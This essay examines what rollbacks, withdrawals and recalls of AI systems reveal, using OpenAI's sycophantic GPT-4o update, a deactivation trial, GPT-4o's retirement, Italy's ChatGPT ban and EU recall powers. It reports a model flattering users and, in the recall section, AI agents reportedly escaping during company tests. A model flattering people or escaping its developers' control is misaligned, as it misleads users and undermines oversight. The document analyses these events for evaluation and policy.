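OpenAI A/B tested the update on a small number of users before the launch, and they seemed to like it. The automated test results also looked mostly good. Some of the expert testers who try each new model before release felt that this one was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of its launch tests measured it. The company gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update.

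The A/B test was the part of the review closest to a controlled experiment, but its results wrongly favored the update. It measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the model. OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs up and thumbs down. A model trained to win approval will probably do well in a test that measures approval, so the test was not a severe one for sycophancy, in Mayo's terms. It may also have been too short. OpenAI said it had concentrated on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A user may enjoy being told they are right to quarrel with their sister, then regret the quarrel months later.

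The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were probably not the only cause of the sycophancy. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

Afterwards OpenAI added tests for sycophancy to its launch checks and promised to announce even subtle updates. It planned an extra trial stage for users who volunteer to give feedback. It also said it would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems even when the A/B tests look good and the only contrary evidence is a tester's judgment. This is an improvement but not yet a stopping rule, because OpenAI has not said how serious testers' concerns must be to block a launch.

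### Off, on and off again

Psychologists and doctors have long tested whether a treatment causes an effect by removing the treatment. In a withdrawal design, a therapist might count how often a child hits classmates over three weeks, rewarding calm behaviour only in the second. If the hitting falls in the second week and rises again in the third, the rewards are the likely reason, because any other cause would have had to start and stop at the same times. Doctors who suspect that a drug has caused a rash stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. Sometimes they restart the drug to see whether the rash returns.

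The sycophancy episode followed the same sequence: the old version, the new one, then the old one again. This is a very good design for studying the model's replies, because restoring the old weights brings back the old model exactly. OpenAI weakened the design slightly by changing the model's instructions a day before it restored the old version, and neither of its accounts includes figures for how often the model flattered people before, during or after the update.

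The design is much weaker for studying the users, because it assumes no carry-over, meaning that the effect of an intervention ends when the intervention does. Suppose a school gives its pupils a chatbot for one term and then takes it away. Let b be their average mark without it, d the immediate effect of having it, and c the carry-over from having used it. The pupils sit every test without the chatbot, so d is 0. But they have stopped practising and lost 10 marks' worth of skill, so c is −10.

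| Term | Chatbot | Average mark | In this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | Off | b | 70 |
| Spring | On | b + d + c | 60 |
| Summer | Off again | b + c | 60 |

If the school compares only the marks just before and after it removed the chatbot, it will see 60 both times and conclude that the chatbot was harmless. Knowing the autumn mark helps, but someone who follows the therapist's reasoning may still be misled into thinking that something else caused the fall, because marks did not recover after the chatbot was removed.

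Carry-over can make a harmful system look useful. If pupils may use a chatbot in tests and it adds 8 marks to their answers, the average might be 70 for pupils who never had it, 68 for those who still have it and 60 for those who had it taken away. Withdrawal lowers the average by 8 marks, which makes the chatbot seem to help, although pupils would have done best if they had never had it.

In both versions, removing the chatbot measures only d. Introducing it measures d + c, and comparing autumn with summer measures c, if nothing else has changed in between. Measuring c therefore requires the autumn figure, but nobody recorded such a figure for most chatbot users.

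Medical researchers deal with carry-over by leaving a gap, called a washout period, until the drug has left the body. If the pupils regained half of their remaining loss each month, their marks would rise to 65 after one month and almost 69 after three. But the longer the school waits, the more likely a new teacher or a rival product is to affect the marks, and waiting cannot remove the carry-over if the pupils never regain the skill.

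### Two weeks without AI

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by choosing at random who has to stop using AI. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services.

Although most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, not for company, those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than the others, by about 0.1 standard deviations. They also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. Two weeks after everyone could use AI again, the gap in loneliness remained, at 0.16 standard deviations.

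That lasting gap is a measured carry-over from the break. If Zhao and colleagues had then swapped the groups, as researchers often do in drug trials, the people returning to AI would have started out less lonely than before, making the comparison unfair. Part of the gap may instead come from the two-week group still using AI less. They said they were, although the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference.

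The effects are small, and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Everyone who took part had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which excludes people who would find that hardest. Every participant had already used ChatGPT for at least a month, so the trial measured the effects of stopping rather than of never having started. People with older accounts benefited more from the break, so the effects of use may build up over time.

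### GPT-4o, removed, restored and retired

The participants in that trial chose to stop, were paid for it, and knew when they could start again, unlike OpenAI's users when GPT-4o disappeared in August 2025. The table is based mainly on the history in Wu (2026), *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

| Date | What happened to GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases it |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI issues the sycophantic update and rolls it back |
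| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces it, and most users lose access |
| 10–13 August 2025 | Altman promises to bring it back, and OpenAI does |
| Late September 2025 | OpenAI confirms that it may switch to another model in sensitive conversations |
| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces the retirement date |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires it |
| 3 April 2026 | Business and education customers lose it in their custom chatbots |

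Users protested within hours of losing GPT-4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman announced on the Sunday that it would return, and it was back by the following Wednesday, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying customers had needed more time to move their work to another model and had preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

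*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from the nine days around the model's removal. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show what the protesters felt but not how many other users agreed with them.

OpenAI could restore GPT-4o within a week because it had kept the model, but this did not restore users' confidence that it would remain available, and they went on campaigning. Wu collected 61,846 posts under the protest's hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. When OpenAI set the final date, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

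Even the software is now only partly recoverable by outsiders. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* says the retired models remain available through the API, but Wu points out that the latest fixed version of GPT-4o there dates from November 2024. On 17 February 2026, OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the model in ChatGPT, so researchers could no longer run the model these users had lost.

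### The harm that stopping can do

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 occasions since 2023 on which companies changed or removed an AI that people used for companionship, including both GPT-4o episodes. For 19 of these, the study compared posts in the relevant Reddit communities from the 90 days before the change with posts from the two weeks after it, using three unrelated communities to account for wider changes in mood. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and the language of grief intensified. On several of these measures, the reaction was worse when people lost a feature that had sustained the relationship, and when the company gave them no practical help, such as a way to export their conversations.

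The evidence comes from software that classifies the wording of posts, so a rise in suicidal expression does not show that suicide attempts rose. The rise could also have occurred without anyone's feelings changing, if distressed people posted more that week and others posted less. But the pattern is consistent enough for companies to take it seriously, especially since they gave inadequate advance notice in 20 of the 30 cases.

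These results don't show that the companions had been good for people, since smokers also feel worse when they give up cigarettes. The finding also doesn't contradict Zhao and colleagues, who studied a voluntary break among people who mostly used AI for practical tasks. In both cases, removal has its own effects, which depend on how it happens. An observer can easily mistake these for effects of the system.

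These effects also complicate the stopping rule. Half of the 30 changes were attempts to improve safety or comply with laws and other outside rules. For example, Character.AI, a companion service, barred users under 18 from open-ended chats after a teenager's suicide. A developer deciding whether to withdraw a dangerous companion has to weigh the harm it is doing against the harm of taking it away. Developers therefore have reason to prepare notice and support in advance, so that they can act both quickly and gently.

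### Italy turns off ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a ban on ChatGPT over privacy concerns. The ban took effect the next day and lasted until late April. Programmers in Italy suddenly lost a tool that those in neighbouring countries kept, so economists treated the ban as a natural experiment in withdrawal.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compared Italians with Austrians and French people before and after the ban. Among Italians who listed an employer or other organisation, the daily chance of publishing a finished version of a program fell by about half, from roughly 2.4% to 1.2% per person, over the first two working days and then recovered. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear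 change, and neither did programmers who listed no organisation.

A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this study with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered over 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and measured output differently. They found that the ban had no significant overall effect on output, though Italians resolved fewer of the bugs and requests on their lists. Less experienced programmers did more without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to record some output in the first two working days, and other people accepted more of their proposed changes. *Beyond Code* (2025), however, estimated that productivity in Italy fell by 8.7% immediately after the ban.

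Researchers have drawn three different answers from a single ban, depending on whom they counted and what they counted as output. The 2024 study deserves more weight than the version it replaced because it covers more people and does not depend on a rare event. Anyone who had based policy on the 2023 headline would have believed that losing ChatGPT halved a programmer's output.

Many Italians also got round the ban. They could use a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a computer appear to be in another country. On the first working day, Google's index of VPN searches, which has a maximum of 100, was 52 points higher in Italy than the researchers' model predicted from other EU countries. Use of hard-to-block entry points to Tor, a network that hides users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week. GitHub Copilot, which also runs on OpenAI's technology, was never banned.

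When people work around a ban, researchers underestimate the effect of losing the tool. If losing ChatGPT would cut output by 10% but half the programmers keep using it through a VPN, researchers will measure a cut of only 5%. Kreitmeir and Raschky therefore say that readers can treat their later estimates as a lower bound. But looking for a workaround also takes time. In 2023 they thought this search probably caused the brief fall in output. If so, they had measured the effect of trying to regain access more than the effect of working without ChatGPT.

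Neither version follows the programmers beyond the second week of April, so neither uses the end of the ban as a second test. If the less experienced programmers really did better without ChatGPT, their output should have fallen when it returned. The ban also came only four months after ChatGPT's release, before many people had time to lose a skill. A similar ban today would interrupt much more established habits, so people's work in its first week would be a poor guide to how they would have worked if they had never used AI.

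### Recall by legal order

Italy's authority acted under privacy law, but the EU's AI Act now has its own recall power, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since 2 August 2026. It covers general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under *Article 93* (official text, AI Act Service Desk), the Commission may ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "where necessary and appropriate". It may first hold talks with the provider. If the provider offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter. Although these are formally requests, another part of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

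The law uses "withdrawal" more narrowly than psychologists do. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, withdrawing an AI system means keeping one that is still in the supply chain from reaching the market, while recalling it means trying to get it returned, taken out of service or disabled after organisations have started using it. These definitions concern AI systems, but Article 93 concerns models, so the Commission may have to decide what recalling a model involves. The answer is fairly obvious for a model on the provider's servers, but the definition's wording may matter a good deal for one with open weights, because it covers any measure *aiming* at a recall, whether or not it works.

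The Commission does not appear to have used the power yet. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies over the summer's break-ins, perhaps that month. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only asked for information. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* adds that the Commission had received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalties. A recall might not have helped much in this case, because the models broke out during the companies' own tests, which could continue after a model had left the market.

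### Correcting a system in use

A product can stay in use during a recall. In December 2023 a driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards through Phoenix, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same truck. The software had misjudged how the towed truck would move. Waymo finished updating its fleet in January 2024 and filed a recall of 444 vehicles the following month. Under American car law, such a repair counts as a recall even when the cars stay on the road and the company has already fixed them.

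The Phoenix collisions were also unusually informative because two cars with the same software made the same mistake in nearly the same situation, which is close to the repeatability that Hansson asks of an experiment. Engineers can recreate such a situation in a simulator and check that the new software avoids the mistake. A chatbot's developer can similarly test whether a new version repeats a particular bad answer, but cannot simulate how a year of such answers affects a person.

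Joe O'Brien, Shaun Ee and Zoe Williams proposed similar measures for AI models in *Deployment Corrections* (2023), borrowing from how security teams respond to cyberattacks. A developer that discovers a danger after release could block particular users, limit how often people can use the model, remove a capability, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They urged developers to prepare these steps in advance, make a team responsible for them, and warn customers about them in contracts. The proposal covers only models whose developers control access to them.

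Developers have since used several of these tools. Anthropic, for example, put filters on Fable 5 and temporarily withdrew the model. Do and colleagues add that, before any such correction, developers could check whether it cuts off a relationship, whether it affects children or other vulnerable people, and whether users have had proper warning and will get practical help.

A rollback, withdrawal or recall can also provide a comparison if the developer plans for one. A company about to retire a model could give everyone notice, then switch it off for a randomly chosen half of its users a month before the rest. This would cost little and would show how losing the model affects people, but not how using it had affected them.

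### What a recall restores

A recall ends people's exposure to a system only if the developer can reach every copy, which it cannot do with open weights. Withdrawing a hosted model does end exposure, and may give researchers a comparison if someone measured the users before the release or if users lost access in random order.

Recalling an AI system does not undo the effects it has already had. The pupils in the example still have an average mark of 60 after the school removes their chatbot. When OpenAI restored the old version, this did not give anyone back a job they had quit on the April update's advice.
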